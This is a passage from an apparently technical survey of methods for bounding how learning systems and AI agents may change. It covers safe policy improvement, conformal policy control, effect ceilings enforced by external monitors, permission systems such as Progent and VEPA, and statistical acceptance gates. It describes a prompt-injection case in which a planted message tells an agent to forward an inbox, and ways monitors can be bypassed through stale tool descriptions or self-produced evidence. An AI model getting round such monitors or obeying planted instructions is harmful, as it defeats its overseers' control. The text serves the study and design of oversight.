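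The environment's own probabilities cancel out of the ratio, so calculating it doesn't require a model of the environment. But the ratios for single steps multiply over an episode. Suppose ρ chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared weight is then 1.04 for one step, 1.04¹⁰⁰ or about 50 for 100 steps, and about 330 million for 500 steps. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of recorded episodes by this figure gives the number of direct trials of the new policy that would be equally informative. A million episodes of 100 steps are as informative as about 20,000 direct trials, and a million episodes of 500 steps are less informative than one. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the task.

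A new policy can also be better than the reference policy in some situations while its advantage is uncertain in others. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets the learner abstain in unclear cases, uses the reference policy's choice there, and checks the improvement on separate data. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method kept its error rate at or below the intended five per cent.

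Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, found a different fault in the usual test. It compares a pessimistic estimate of the new policy with an optimistic estimate of the old one, even though both policies will face the same world. One of their examples has two possible worlds and two alternatives to the reference policy:

| Policy | Return in world 1 | Return in world 2 | Smallest gain over the reference |
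|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First alternative | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second alternative | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Equal mixture of the alternatives | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The mixture gains 0.5 over the reference policy in both worlds. It still fails the usual test, because its worst return, 1.5, is below the reference policy's best, 2. Even the reference policy would fail this test against itself, since its worst return is 1.

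Petrik and colleagues instead choose the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the reference across all plausible worlds. The reference has a gain of zero over itself, so the chosen policy can't be worse than the reference in any of those worlds. They prove that finding this policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their faster approximation assumes that the effects of the reference policy's actions are known exactly. Laroche and colleagues object that if the reference policy sometimes takes every available action, the method treats the whole estimated model as exact and the protection is lost.

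### Copying the reference where records are scarce

Laroche and colleagues' own method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), makes the decision separately for each action in each situation. The designers set a threshold N. If the records contain an action fewer than N times in a situation, the new policy must copy the reference policy's probability for it. The algorithm gives all the remaining probability in that situation to the action with the highest estimated value among those recorded at least N times.

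Suppose the reference policy chooses among three actions with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and their estimated values are 1, 2 and 4. The third action has too few records, so it keeps its probability of 0.2. The algorithm may adjust the other two, and it gives their combined probability of 0.8 to the second action, which has the higher estimated value. The new policy is (0, 0.8, 0.2).

The estimated value rises from 1.9 to 2.4. The third action contributes the same amount to both figures, so the gain of 0.5 doesn't depend on that action's estimated value. If its true value were −10, the new policy would still be better than the old one by 0.5. An algorithm that used all three estimates would have chosen the third action every time.

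Over many steps, errors in the estimated model can accumulate. For an environment with S states and K actions, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the new policy's return is no more than ζ below the reference policy's, where

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × ln(2SK × 2ˢ/δ) ) − (gain in the estimated model).

V is the largest possible return. The factor 2ˢ appears because the estimated probabilities must be accurate for every possible set of next states.

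"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" reports a test of the algorithm, SPIBB, on a grid of 25 squares with four moves. A move succeeds 75 per cent of the time, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the far corner. The reference policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. The experiment was repeated 100,000 times with fresh records, and the results were averaged over all runs and over the worst one per cent. Ordinary learning improved on the reference policy on average but quite often produced catastrophic policies, which relied on actions that appeared in the records only once or twice, with a lucky outcome each time. SPIBB stayed at or above the reference policy's level even in the worst runs, except with a low threshold and only ten recorded episodes.

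The theorem does not explain this success. With γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and N = 20 (one of the thresholds they used), the first term of ζ is about 128, but no policy can lose more than 1. Bringing that term down to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of every action in every state where the policy may change.

Laroche and colleagues also built a version for neural networks and tested it on a simulated helicopter. Standard deep Q-learning performed worse than the reference policy on average. The SPIBB version improved average performance at every threshold from 1 upwards, and improved the worst tenth of runs at thresholds of 8 and above.

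A variant of SPIBB can lower the probability of a poorly sampled action but not raise it. It did better than the original in most of the paper's tests, but the proof doesn't cover it. Like a likelihood-ratio cap, the variant can drop a rare precaution, and it can do so based on only a few records. The original keeps the precaution at its old frequency until there are enough records to judge it.

### Permission that grows with evidence

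Suppose more records arrive, the third action passes the threshold, and the estimated values stay the same. The algorithm no longer has to copy any probabilities, so it moves all the probability to the third action and the policy becomes (0, 0, 1). The total variation distance from the reference policy rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

The number of records for an action can only increase. With a fixed threshold, new data can therefore only remove restrictions, so the permitted set grows. Under a tighten-only bound, the permitted set can only shrink, so designers can examine the first set knowing that every later policy will come from it. In the SPIBB example, by contrast, the first set did not include (0, 0, 1). With SPIBB, designers know in advance that a later policy's return is unlikely to be far below the reference policy's, but they do not know what that policy will do.

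A tighten-only bound could permit (0, 0, 1) only if it started at 0.8 or more, before anyone had the evidence. A bound of 0.5 would never permit it, but would allow (0, 0.3, 0.7) from the first day, and that policy places most of the probability on the least understood action. SPIBB forbids that policy until the records support it, so it is stricter than the tighten-only bound about untested change, though less strict about total change.

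Designers may tighten the performance requirement over time by reducing the margin ζ, but they may never increase ζ. Reducing it shrinks the set of policies whose true return is acceptable. The system can't observe that set directly, so it can adopt only policies that the evidence shows to be acceptable. This smaller set usually grows as records accumulate.

Designers can also let a permission grow within a fixed limit. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studies the best-of-N sampling that approximates a quantilizer, in which N is also the likelihood-ratio cap. Its rule keeps N = 1 unless a lower confidence limit shows an improvement over the reference policy. With more data, the rule approaches the best choice on a fixed list of values, but the largest N on the list still caps behaviour however much evidence arrives. The paper's "no-harm guarantee"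 holds only in the limit of large samples.

### A safety proof that failed

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt, because one extra record can change an action from untouchable to unrestricted. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget. In each state s, the new policy must satisfy

Σₐ e(s, a) × |π(a|s) − ρ(a|s)| ≤ ε,

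where e(s, a) is an error estimate that shrinks with the square root of the number of records. This is a total variation bound that charges more for changes to poorly understood actions. With four times as many records of every action, the policy may move twice as far.

Nadjahi and colleagues claimed that the method was provably safe. Their main proof assumed that uncertainty doesn't grow too fast along a path, meaning that the average error at the next step is less than 1/γ times the error at the current step. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that this assumption fails in a very simple environment. From the starting state, a single action leads to one of n end states with equal probability. The end states split the records, so each has about 1/n as many as the starting state and an error about √n times as large.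 At γ = 0.95, two end states are enough to break the assumption.

By then, two other papers had repeated the safety claim. Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by also requiring the new policy to have a non-negative average advantage over the reference policy in every state of the estimated model. This version is provably safe. A different adaptation, which has no safety proof, performed best among the SPIBB algorithms on their two benchmarks. They also found that the bounds guaranteed by the provably safe methods become useful only with "huge amounts of data".

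Later researchers have tried to reduce that requirement. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) sought stronger guarantees for the same kind of problem. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* uses known structure in the environment to learn more from each record. But in both the original SPIBB work and the correction, the version that performed best had no safety proof.

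### Letting safe data set the cap

Designers who cap the likelihood ratio have to choose a number for the cap. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) lets them state an acceptable level of risk instead and use records from a safe policy to work out the cap.

Estimating the risk of many candidate policies and deploying the boldest one that looks safe is a biased method, because the estimates for some of the safe-looking candidates will be too low by chance. If 20 candidates are all too risky and each has an independent five per cent chance of looking safe, at least one will look safe about 64 per cent of the time.

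Conformal policy control arranges the candidates in order from safe to bold. It takes a safe policy ρ and an optimized policy π*, gives each action the smaller of π*'s probability and β times ρ's probability, and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. A very small β gives back ρ, and a large β gives π*. Suppose the refund program's optimized policy refers with probability 0.10, refunds with probability 0.80 and closes accounts with probability 0.10:

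| β | Policy after clipping (refer, refund, close) | Largest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | 1 |
| 0.5 | (0.67, 0.30, 0.03) | 3.3 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | 5 |
| 2 | (0.33, 0.60, 0.07) | 6.7 |
| 10 | (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) | 10 |

The algorithm starts from the smallest β and estimates each policy's risk by reweighting the safe policy's records. It adds a correction for the unseen case, using the largest possible loss and weight. It stops before the first β whose corrected risk exceeds the tolerance. If every account closure is a mistake and the shop tolerates mistakes in five per cent of requests, perfect knowledge of the risk would allow β = 1. With 100 records that match the true frequencies, the correction limits the likelihood ratio to about 2.6. With 10,000 such records, the ratio can reach about 4.95.

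The method guarantees that the expected loss is at most the tolerance plus an instability term, which depends on how much the chosen β would change if one record were different. For losses between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, an average relative change of one per cent adds at most 0.0095. The method assumes that the safe policy's true risk is within the tolerance and that the mix of incoming situations stays the same, but it assumes nothing about how the optimized policy was trained. The theorem also uses exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

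Prinster and colleagues tested the policy controller on three kinds of task:

- In active learning on three datasets, where a system chooses which examples to learn from, the controller kept the rate of forbidden choices at the target of 0.2 and still reduced prediction error. In some cases the error was lower than without control.
- In a simulated version of biological sequence design, with sequences of 32 symbols, more than 80 per cent of the uncontrolled system's proposals soon became infeasible. The controller held this rate to the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the system wasted fewer trials.
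- On a two-dimensional optimization problem with a tolerance of 0.4, violations stayed well below the target at all three settings tested. The standard method exceeded it at all three.

A related experiment on medical question-answering used the underlying statistical method to filter claims without changing the policy. The average share of false claims over 25 random splits of the data was at or below every target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the competing methods.

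These results show that control need not reduce performance when bad actions waste effort. But the tolerances are far too high for serious harm. If losses run from 0 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 5, the correction alone requires about five million records for the method to certify a risk of one in a million. The guarantee is also an average over situations and over possible sets of records, so the risk to a particular customer may be much higher.

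High-confidence improvement can only accept or reject a finished policy, while conformal policy control can make an unsafe policy safe enough to run by pulling it back towards ρ. Conformal policy control recalculates its cap in each round, so the cap can rise. A tighten-only version could keep the lower of the old and new caps. But the earliest calibration has the fewest records, so a program that started with 100 records would stay below a ratio of about 2.6 even after it had 10,000, enough to support a cap nearly twice as high.

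### Harm that the score leaves out

All these guarantees apply only to the return or loss that somebody chose to measure. Suppose the shop scores its program on how quickly it disposes of requests without involving staff, giving 1 for closing an account, 0.9 for a refund and 0 for a referral. The reference policy scores 0.091 per request. It closes an account once in every hundred requests, so with a threshold of 20 records, SPIBB will copy the reference policy's probability of closing an account for about the first 2,000 requests. It then moves all the probability to closing accounts. The score rises to 1, and the cost of wrongful closures, at 100 each, rises from 1 to 100 per request.

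The safety guarantee has fully held here, because the return has gone up. More records would only increase confidence in that result. The self-driving cars that blocked on-ramps in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment would pass the same kind of test, because average speed rose.

Researchers acknowledge this limit. Laroche and colleagues call safety an overloaded term and restrict their own claims to uncertainty about how the environment behaves. Petrik and colleagues assume the system has access to the true reward. In conformal policy control, a harm counts only if the user has declared it as a loss and can recognize it in the records.

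Some harms are missing from the score for practical reasons. Laroche and colleagues give the example of clinical tests and crop management, where the outcome of a decision may take years to appear. Other harms are in the score but too rare to show up in the data. If a new action earns an extra 0.1 each time but has a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 2,000, it loses 0.1 on average. Twenty records of the action will include no disaster 99.8 per cent of the time. SPIBB's theorem still holds, because V has to include the disaster, but the margin ζ becomes wide enough to allow the loss.

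Where people can measure a harm quickly and easily, as with infeasible sequences, bounding performance has a clear advantage over limiting behaviour. It allows large changes that a limit on behaviour would forbid, and it can detect small changes with bad effects. It also permits separate limits for separate harms. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines safe policy improvement with a shield, which blocks actions that have too high an estimated risk of breaking a safety rule, though someone still has to state that rule.

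A cap on behaviour can cover the harms that nobody stated. Let C(π) be the expected unmeasured cost of a policy, and let its true value be J(π) − C(π). A performance guarantee limits the fall in J to ζ and does not limit C at all. A likelihood-ratio cap of c on occupancy holds C(π) to at most c × C(ρ), as long as costs are never negative. The true value can then fall by at most

ζ + (c − 1) × C(ρ).

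In the shop example, a cap of 2 limits the extra cost of wrongful closures to 1 per request, instead of 99. But the same cap would also have ruled out (0, 0, 1) in the SPIBB example, because that policy makes the third action five times as likely as the reference policy does. It would have been ruled out no matter how many records showed that the third action was best.

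## Fixing a ceiling on permitted effects

A cap on behaviour limits how often the refund program closes accounts. The shop could instead remove the program's access to the account-closing function. No policy could then cause losses from wrongful closures, and the program could still start refunding every request, which a cap of 2 forbids.

An effect ceiling extends this approach to everything a system can do. The ceiling is a fixed set of permitted effects, and software outside the system blocks the rest. Nobody has to measure how far the policy has moved, or even be able to read the policy. If the ceiling contains exactly the effects that the reference policy ρ can produce, it bans whatever ρ never does, as a likelihood-ratio cap would, but it doesn't limit how often the permitted effects occur. An effect that occurs once in a million episodes under ρ could become routine. The shop therefore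 has to either forbid all account closures, including justified ones, or let the program close any number of accounts.

### Changing authority below a fixed ceiling

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, apply the idea to AI agents that keep changing after a user has authorized them. Such an agent may store new memories, learn skills, add tools or hand work to other agents. The permission it holds came from a user who had seen only its earlier state. In their model, each grant of permission involves three things:

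- the effect ceiling B, which is the set of all effects the agent may ever produce under the grant;
- the active authority Pₜ, which is the part of B that the agent may use at time t;
- the transition envelope, which lists the kinds of change in the agent or its task that the grant survives.

A monitor outside the agent enforces all three. When the software running the agent proposes a new active authority P_prop, the monitor applies

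Pₜ = P_prop ∩ B.

The agent can give up authority at any time, but to gain authority or exchange one permission for another, it needs the kind of evidence that the grant specifies. Active authority can therefore rise as well as fall, and an agent can regain a permission it gave up. Only B is fixed. It plays the same role as the initial bound ε₀ in a tighten-only constraint, because every later authority lies inside it. Replacing B requires a new grant from the user. A grant can also limit the number of protected actions, so the shop could issue a separate grant for ten account closures.

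The envelope works independently of the ceiling. If the agent changes in a way the envelope does not list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if every effect in use is still inside B. For example, a user might approve an agent that runs on one company's model, and the agent might later switch to another company's. Its possible effects may be the same as before, but the user never approved the system that now chooses among them.

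### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang prove that no amount of self-modification can take a system's protected effects outside the ceilings that users have issued. The proof distinguishes between the effects an action requests and the effects it causes. Let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor takes action a to request, and Eff(S, a) the effects that a actually has when the agent is in state S. The theorem has four main premises:

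- **Complete mediation.** Every protected effect comes from an action that the monitor has admitted.
- **Sound effect descriptions.** Eff(S, a) always lies inside Req(a), so no action does more than its description states.
- **Attenuating delegation.** An agent that hands work to another agent can pass on only authority that it holds itself, and chains of delegation are finite.
- **Monitor integrity.** The agent cannot alter the monitor, its stored grants or its log.

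The monitor admits an action only if Req(a) lies inside the active authority. For every admitted action,

Eff(Sₜ, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B.

The first inclusion holds because the description is sound, the second because the monitor admitted the action, and the third because Pₜ is an intersection with B. If a subagent takes the action, its authority lies inside its parent's, which lies inside the grandparent's, and so on. The chain is finite, so it ends at a ceiling that a user issued. Complete mediation ensures that no protected effect arises any other way, so the result holds for the whole run.

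The detailed version of the theorem also requires the monitor to justify each action under a single grant. Otherwise an agent could combine two narrow grants to justify an action that neither covers.

Other researchers have worked out the delegation premise separately. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves by the same kind of induction that authority never grows as one skill calls another. *DelegateGuard* (2026) gives a practical rule that a delegated grant may not exceed its parent in purpose, data types, operations or destinations, and must allow fewer further delegations. In its example, an agent that summarizes contracts may create a formatting assistant that can send text only to the user. If the agent tries to give the assistant an external web address as a destination, the system rejects the grant before the assistant starts.

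The proof makes no assumption about the agent's policy, goals or competence, so it holds even for a system much more capable than the one the user approved. The hard part is describing the effects correctly. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which a tool gains network access without the monitor's knowledge. The monitor applies its rule correctly to an outdated description, and there is no limit to the number of effects outside the ceiling. Checking the list of tools is not enough, because a tool can keep its name while the remote service behind it changes. The theorem also covers only effects that pass through the monitor, so it does not cover the effects of a successor running elsewhere.

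### A coding agent learns a new skill

Suppose a user lets a coding agent read a repository, edit its source files and run tests on the local machine. The agent later learns a skill that replaces the local test routine with one that reports results to a remote service. Its proposed authority now includes network access. What happens next depends on both the ceiling and the envelope:

| | Envelope allows new networked skills | Envelope does not allow them |
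|---|---|---|
| **Ceiling includes reports to the service** | The agent gains network access once it meets the evidence condition | The monitor suspends the grant |
| **Ceiling excludes network access** | The agent can still read, edit and run local tests, but the monitor blocks the new routine | The monitor suspends the grant |

In the lower left case, intersecting the proposal with B removes network access, whatever evidence supports the proposal. The agent may keep the skill in memory, but this does not permit it to use the network. If it has discarded its old test routine, it can't finish the task without a new grant. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime for self-evolving agents in which activating a skill likewise does not grant the file or shell access that its tools need.

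The authority a task requires can also change while the agent stays the same. After testing, the coding agent may have to push its work to a shared server. Its model, memory and tools have not changed, but this step affects something outside the local machine. A monitor that checks only for new tools would miss this, so Zhang and Zhang count a new phase of the task as a change that the envelope has to cover.

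### Why the agent's own evidence cannot raise the ceiling

Suppose the ceiling includes network access, and the agent gains it after 20 successful test runs in a row. The agent runs these tests itself and may have written some of them, so the user can't assume the condition will keep a badly behaved agent off the network. The user has to plan for the active authority reaching B.

But it can't go beyond B, because the intersection applies whatever the evidence shows. Zhang and Zhang conclude that weak evidence is acceptable below the ceiling as long as nobody treats it as a security boundary. A record of passing tests helps predict whether an agent will handle more authority reliably, and withholding network access until the agent has that record reduces the harm from honest mistakes. To guarantee anything tighter than B, the condition must include something the agent can't produce with its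 current authority, such as a person's signature or an independent evaluator's assessment.

This argument counts against schemes that give agents more autonomy for good performance, if that can eventually remove the last limit. In the worst case, the agent has the authority of the highest stage it can reach through its own conduct, even if it is now at the lowest. Evidence also tends to accumulate, so active authority rises towards B. The software can counter this by dropping permissions that the agent hasn't used for a while. That reduces everyday exposure but does not improve the worst case, because the agent can earn the permissions back.

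### Progent and VEPA

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a permission system whose rules state which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes revisions as the agent works. A solver for logical formulas then checks whether the revised rules allow any call that the current rules block. If they don't, the system adopts them at once. Otherwise the revision needs approval, even if it removes more permissions than it adds. Between approvals, each set of allowed calls contains the next, as the policy sets Π₀, Π₁ and so on do under a tighten-only bound.

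In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs approval to read mail and post. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is alice, Progent restricts posts to that name without asking for approval. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. To follow it, the agent would need permission to send email, which the approver can refuse.

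Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read. With agents based on GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. But the approver in this test accepted every expansion, so the nesting guarantee provided no protection, and the improvement came from the language model's rules. Without revisions, the initial rules reduced the share to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only six per cent of revisions were expansions, so this review interrupted the work fairly rarely.

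An approver can widen Progent's rules repeatedly, so approval alone sets no ceiling. Designers can set a partial ceiling by adding fixed rules that permanently forbid certain calls. Any call the fixed rules do not mention still depends on the adjustable rules, so someone has to identify the dangerous calls in advance. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proves that in a different permission system, under stated conditions, adding a restriction can never enlarge the set of permitted actions or resources.

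In *VEPA*, Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) describe a system for updating an agent's safety rules while the agent is in use. The rules allow or refuse an action according to features such as the recipient and the sensitivity of the data. After each round of feedback, a language model proposes changes, and a verifier accepts the new set only if every rule is valid and no action is allowed by one rule and refused by another. These checks do not prevent an update from loosening the rules.

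These checks keep the rules consistent but do not prevent updates from loosening them. Suppose the only rule forbids sending confidential data to outsiders. An update that replaces it with a rule allowing such messages would pass the verifier, because the result is one valid rule with no conflict. Whether VEPA would choose that update depends on the feedback, and its search gives equal weight to correcting unsafe approvals and unnecessary refusals.

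VEPA activates a new rule only when enough examples support it, and by default 13 supporting examples with no contradictions are enough. Under VEPA's own statistical model, such a rule still has about a 49 per cent chance of being wrong more than five per cent of the time. In a test that combined three benchmarks, VEPA still scored 0.86 on the actions its rules covered, on a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 for the best rival. Updates reversed 3.8 per cent of decisions that had been correct, the lowest share among the methods tested. VEPA guarantees consistency only after a language model has translated each action into the features that the rules use, and that translation can be wrong.

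VEPA is designed to correct rules that are too permissive or too restrictive, but if its rules could only tighten, it couldn't correct the restrictive ones. Designers could combine VEPA with an effect ceiling, B, by letting its rules propose the active authority and intersecting the result with B. A mistaken update could then make the agent too permissive within B, but could not permit effects outside it.

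### Permitted effects that add up to harm

A user who approves a ceiling of 20 effects has also allowed 400 ordered pairs of effects and 8,000 ordered triples, and is unlikely to have considered most of them. Zhang and Zhang's theorem covers effects one at a time. The ceiling may permit both reading a confidential file and sending a message, but the message may reveal the file's contents. Similarly, two changes to the agent that the envelope allows may together give it abilities that neither provides alone. Zhang and Zhang call this the main open problem in their model.

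A monitor that tracks earlier steps can catch some of these combinations. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, consider a request to send an approved recipient a file that the agent assembled from data the user said must never leave. Their monitor records where each file came from, and their approval screen shows the user the combined consequence instead of just the next step. The monitor detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, unsafe effects fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work.

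*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) combines the restrictions on all the tools in a chain, so adding a tool can never relax them. It argues that reviewers therefore need to assess only the new tool. That conclusion is too strong if the harm comes from combining tools, because restrictions that were adequate for the old chain may be inadequate for the new one.

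Some violations can't be detected even from a complete record of the run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant breaks this rule if, with the same free slots, it offers different times depending on whether a busy slot is a confidential interview or an ordinary meeting. Any single set of offers could have come from an assistant that ignored the reason, so a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't flag any of these violations. Finding them requires comparing runs, which none of the six protection systems surveyed in the paper does. If the assistant's choices are partly random, even a comparison gives only statistical evidence.

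The theorem doesn't cover intent either. A coding agent with permission to edit source files can fix a fault or delete working code, and both are within the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang include a separate check on whether an action serves the user's goal, but it depends on judgment and the proof does not use it. They also report no experiments and give no general method for choosing B. A smaller ceiling would rule out more harmful combinations, but an agent that needs permission to edit files could still make harmful edits.

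## Approving each modification by proof or test

A system can stay below its effect ceiling and still get worse at its job. To prevent this, designers can put every modification through an acceptance gate. Gates differ in the evidence they require before a change takes effect.

### Rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber set the strictest standard of evidence in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary, possibly poor, problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, initial code and utility function, along with anything the designers know about the environment. The program systematically tests possible proofs until it finds one showing that a particular rewrite would be useful.

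"Useful" here means better than continuing to search. Suppose one rewrite would add 10 units of expected utility, but a little more searching would probably find another that adds 15, and making the first would rule out the second. The machine can't prove that it should make the first rewrite now, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, and that the machine therefore can't get stuck at a local maximum.

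This conclusion is only as good as the axioms and the utility function. If the utility function were the shop's score for clearing requests quickly, the machine could prove that it should close every account. The proof requirement also does not limit how far a single rewrite may move the system from its original behaviour.

The gate is also not permanent, because the machine may rewrite even the proof searcher, as *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) explains. According to *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber's short history of AI, the optimality result covers even rewrites that destroy the searcher. A bound that can only tighten needs a gate that the system can't remove, even when it can prove that removal would be useful.

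The main practical obstacle is finding the proofs. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that a Gödel machine can handle uncertain environments by using probabilistic models. But both the model and the proof are hard to obtain for a complex learning system.

### An error budget for the whole run

Tests are easier to obtain than proofs, but their errors accumulate. If each accepted change has an independent one per cent chance of being a mistake, the chance that 100 changes include no mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. After 500 changes it is below one per cent. Proofs don't have this problem because their main risk is a flaw in the axioms or the proof checker, which they all share. If the axioms are true and the checker works, every theorem is true, however many the machine has proved.

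Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and set a single allowance for error across the entire run. Each test compares a candidate with the current version on a stated objective. An error means accepting a candidate that performs the same or worse on that objective.

Their original schedule gives the nth test an error probability of 6α/(π²n²), where α is the error probability allowed over the whole run. Since the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, these probabilities add up to α. With α = 0.05, the error probability is 0.030 for the first test, 0.0003 for the tenth and 0.000003 for the hundredth. The experiments in the current version of the paper use α/(n(n + 1)), which also adds up to α.

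The proof is that the probability of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the individual mistakes' probabilities, which is at most α. The tests need not be independent, and the system may choose each proposal based on earlier results. But each test has to be valid given everything that happened before it, which usually requires fresh data. Rejected proposals also use up the allowance, because every test carried a risk of error.

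If the objective never changes, then with probability at least 1 − α every accepted change is a real improvement. The guarantee doesn't limit the total change in behaviour, because each candidate is compared only with the current version. The guarantee also assumes that the system can't alter the test, the data or the record of the remaining allowance.

### Betting against the new version

Wu and colleagues' main test works like a series of bets. The bettor starts with a total of 1 and, on each randomly chosen task, bets a fifth of the total that the candidate will beat the current version. A win multiplies the total by 1.2, a loss multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the expected total never rises, which makes the total a supermartingale.

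By Ville's inequality, the probability that a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 ever reaches 1/a is at most a. The gate can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 1/a, and its error probability is at most a however often it checks. With the schedule α/(n(n + 1)) and α = 0.05, the first candidate has to raise the stake to 40, which takes 21 wins in a row, and the tenth has to raise it to 2,200, which takes 43.

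Researchers discussing tiling agents, which build successors that share their goals, suggested a martingale condition for the whole sequence of modifications. Each version gets a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 means an irreversible catastrophe, and the expected score must never fall from one version to the next. The probability of avoiding catastrophe forever is then at least the current score, because the expected score can't exceed the probability that the score is above 0. Critics objected that the condition only restates the goal, and doubted that tests could establish it if the system's circumstances kept changing.

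An error budget satisfies this condition if "catastrophe" means a mistaken acceptance. Let the score be 0 after any mistake, and otherwise 1 minus the remaining budget. A test with error probability *a* lowers the chance of having made no mistakes by at most *a*. It also reduces the remaining budget by *a*, which raises the score by *a* if no mistake occurs. The expected score therefore never falls, and with a budget of 0.05 it starts at 0.95.

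The critics' second objection still applies. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the data requires a new argument that the test is valid. The budget also counts every mistake equally, whether the change was useless or disastrous.

### What the budget costs

Wu and colleagues tested their gate on a program that chooses how finely to divide an interval when calculating integrals. They ran each rule 2,000 times, with 40 proposals per run. The table gives the results for the looser of two accuracy requirements.

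| Rule | Runs with a mistaken acceptance | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test at 5% | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test within the error budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

The proper test clearly beats quick screening, though it takes about nine times as many comparisons. The error budget adds nothing here, because a fixed five per cent test also produced no errors and used slightly fewer comparisons. Even quick screening produced no errors and reached the same final success rate under the stricter accuracy requirement.

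In simulations with weaker evidence, the budget reduced mistakes. The share of runs with at least one mistaken acceptance fell from 3.35–3.95 per cent to 0.15–0.20 per cent. Nearly all the mistaken acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, but it also blocked useful changes. When the largest available gain was 0.10, runs under the budget accepted an average of 0.32 useful changes, compared with 1.30 under the fixed five per cent test.

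The researchers also ran two rounds on an image classifier. In each round, they trained three copies of the current model at different learning rates, then tested the most promising one on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points more accurate than the current model and passed. The second scored 0.4 points higher during development but 0.02 points lower in the test, so the gate rejected it. A fixed five per cent test would have given the same results.

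The budget can also stop progress in the long run. Suppose no test result is more than C times as likely for a real improvement as for a change with no effect. A test with error probability a then accepts a real improvement with probability at most Ca. The error probabilities of all the tests add up to at most α, so the expected number of acceptances is at most Cα, even if the system runs for ever. Wu and colleagues prove this, but they note that C can be as large as 2⁵¹² with 512 win-or-lose observations per test, so the theorem cannot be used to predict when a practical system would stop.

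A system can avoid the limit by collecting more evidence as the error probabilities shrink. Suppose the designers want an 80 per cent chance of accepting a true gain of 0.1, where each observation lies between −1 and 1. A formula in the paper shows that about 2,000 observations are enough for the first test, 3,300 for the tenth and 5,800 for the thousandth. The budget is practical where data are easy to collect, but a system with a fixed amount of data per test will accept fewer and fewer real improvements.

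### Sorting changes into safe and unsafe

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considers gates that classify each change as safe or unsafe from a few measured features. Scrivens sets two conditions for safe self-improvement. Over all steps, the probabilities of accepting an unsafe change must sum to a finite number, which keeps the total risk bounded, and the probabilities of accepting a safe change must sum to infinity, so that the system never stops changing.

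When safe and unsafe changes look alike, limiting the total risk of accepting unsafe changes also limits how many safe ones a gate can accept. Suppose no combination of features is more than 20 times as common among safe changes as among unsafe ones. A gate that accepts an unsafe change with probability δ then accepts a safe change with probability at most 20δ. If the values of δ for all proposals in a run add up to 0.05, the gate will accept at most one safe change on average, even if every proposal is safe.

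Scrivens's theorem also covers cases where the ratio has no upper limit. Let A be the probability of accepting a safe change. Hölder's inequality gives

A ≤ C × δ^β,

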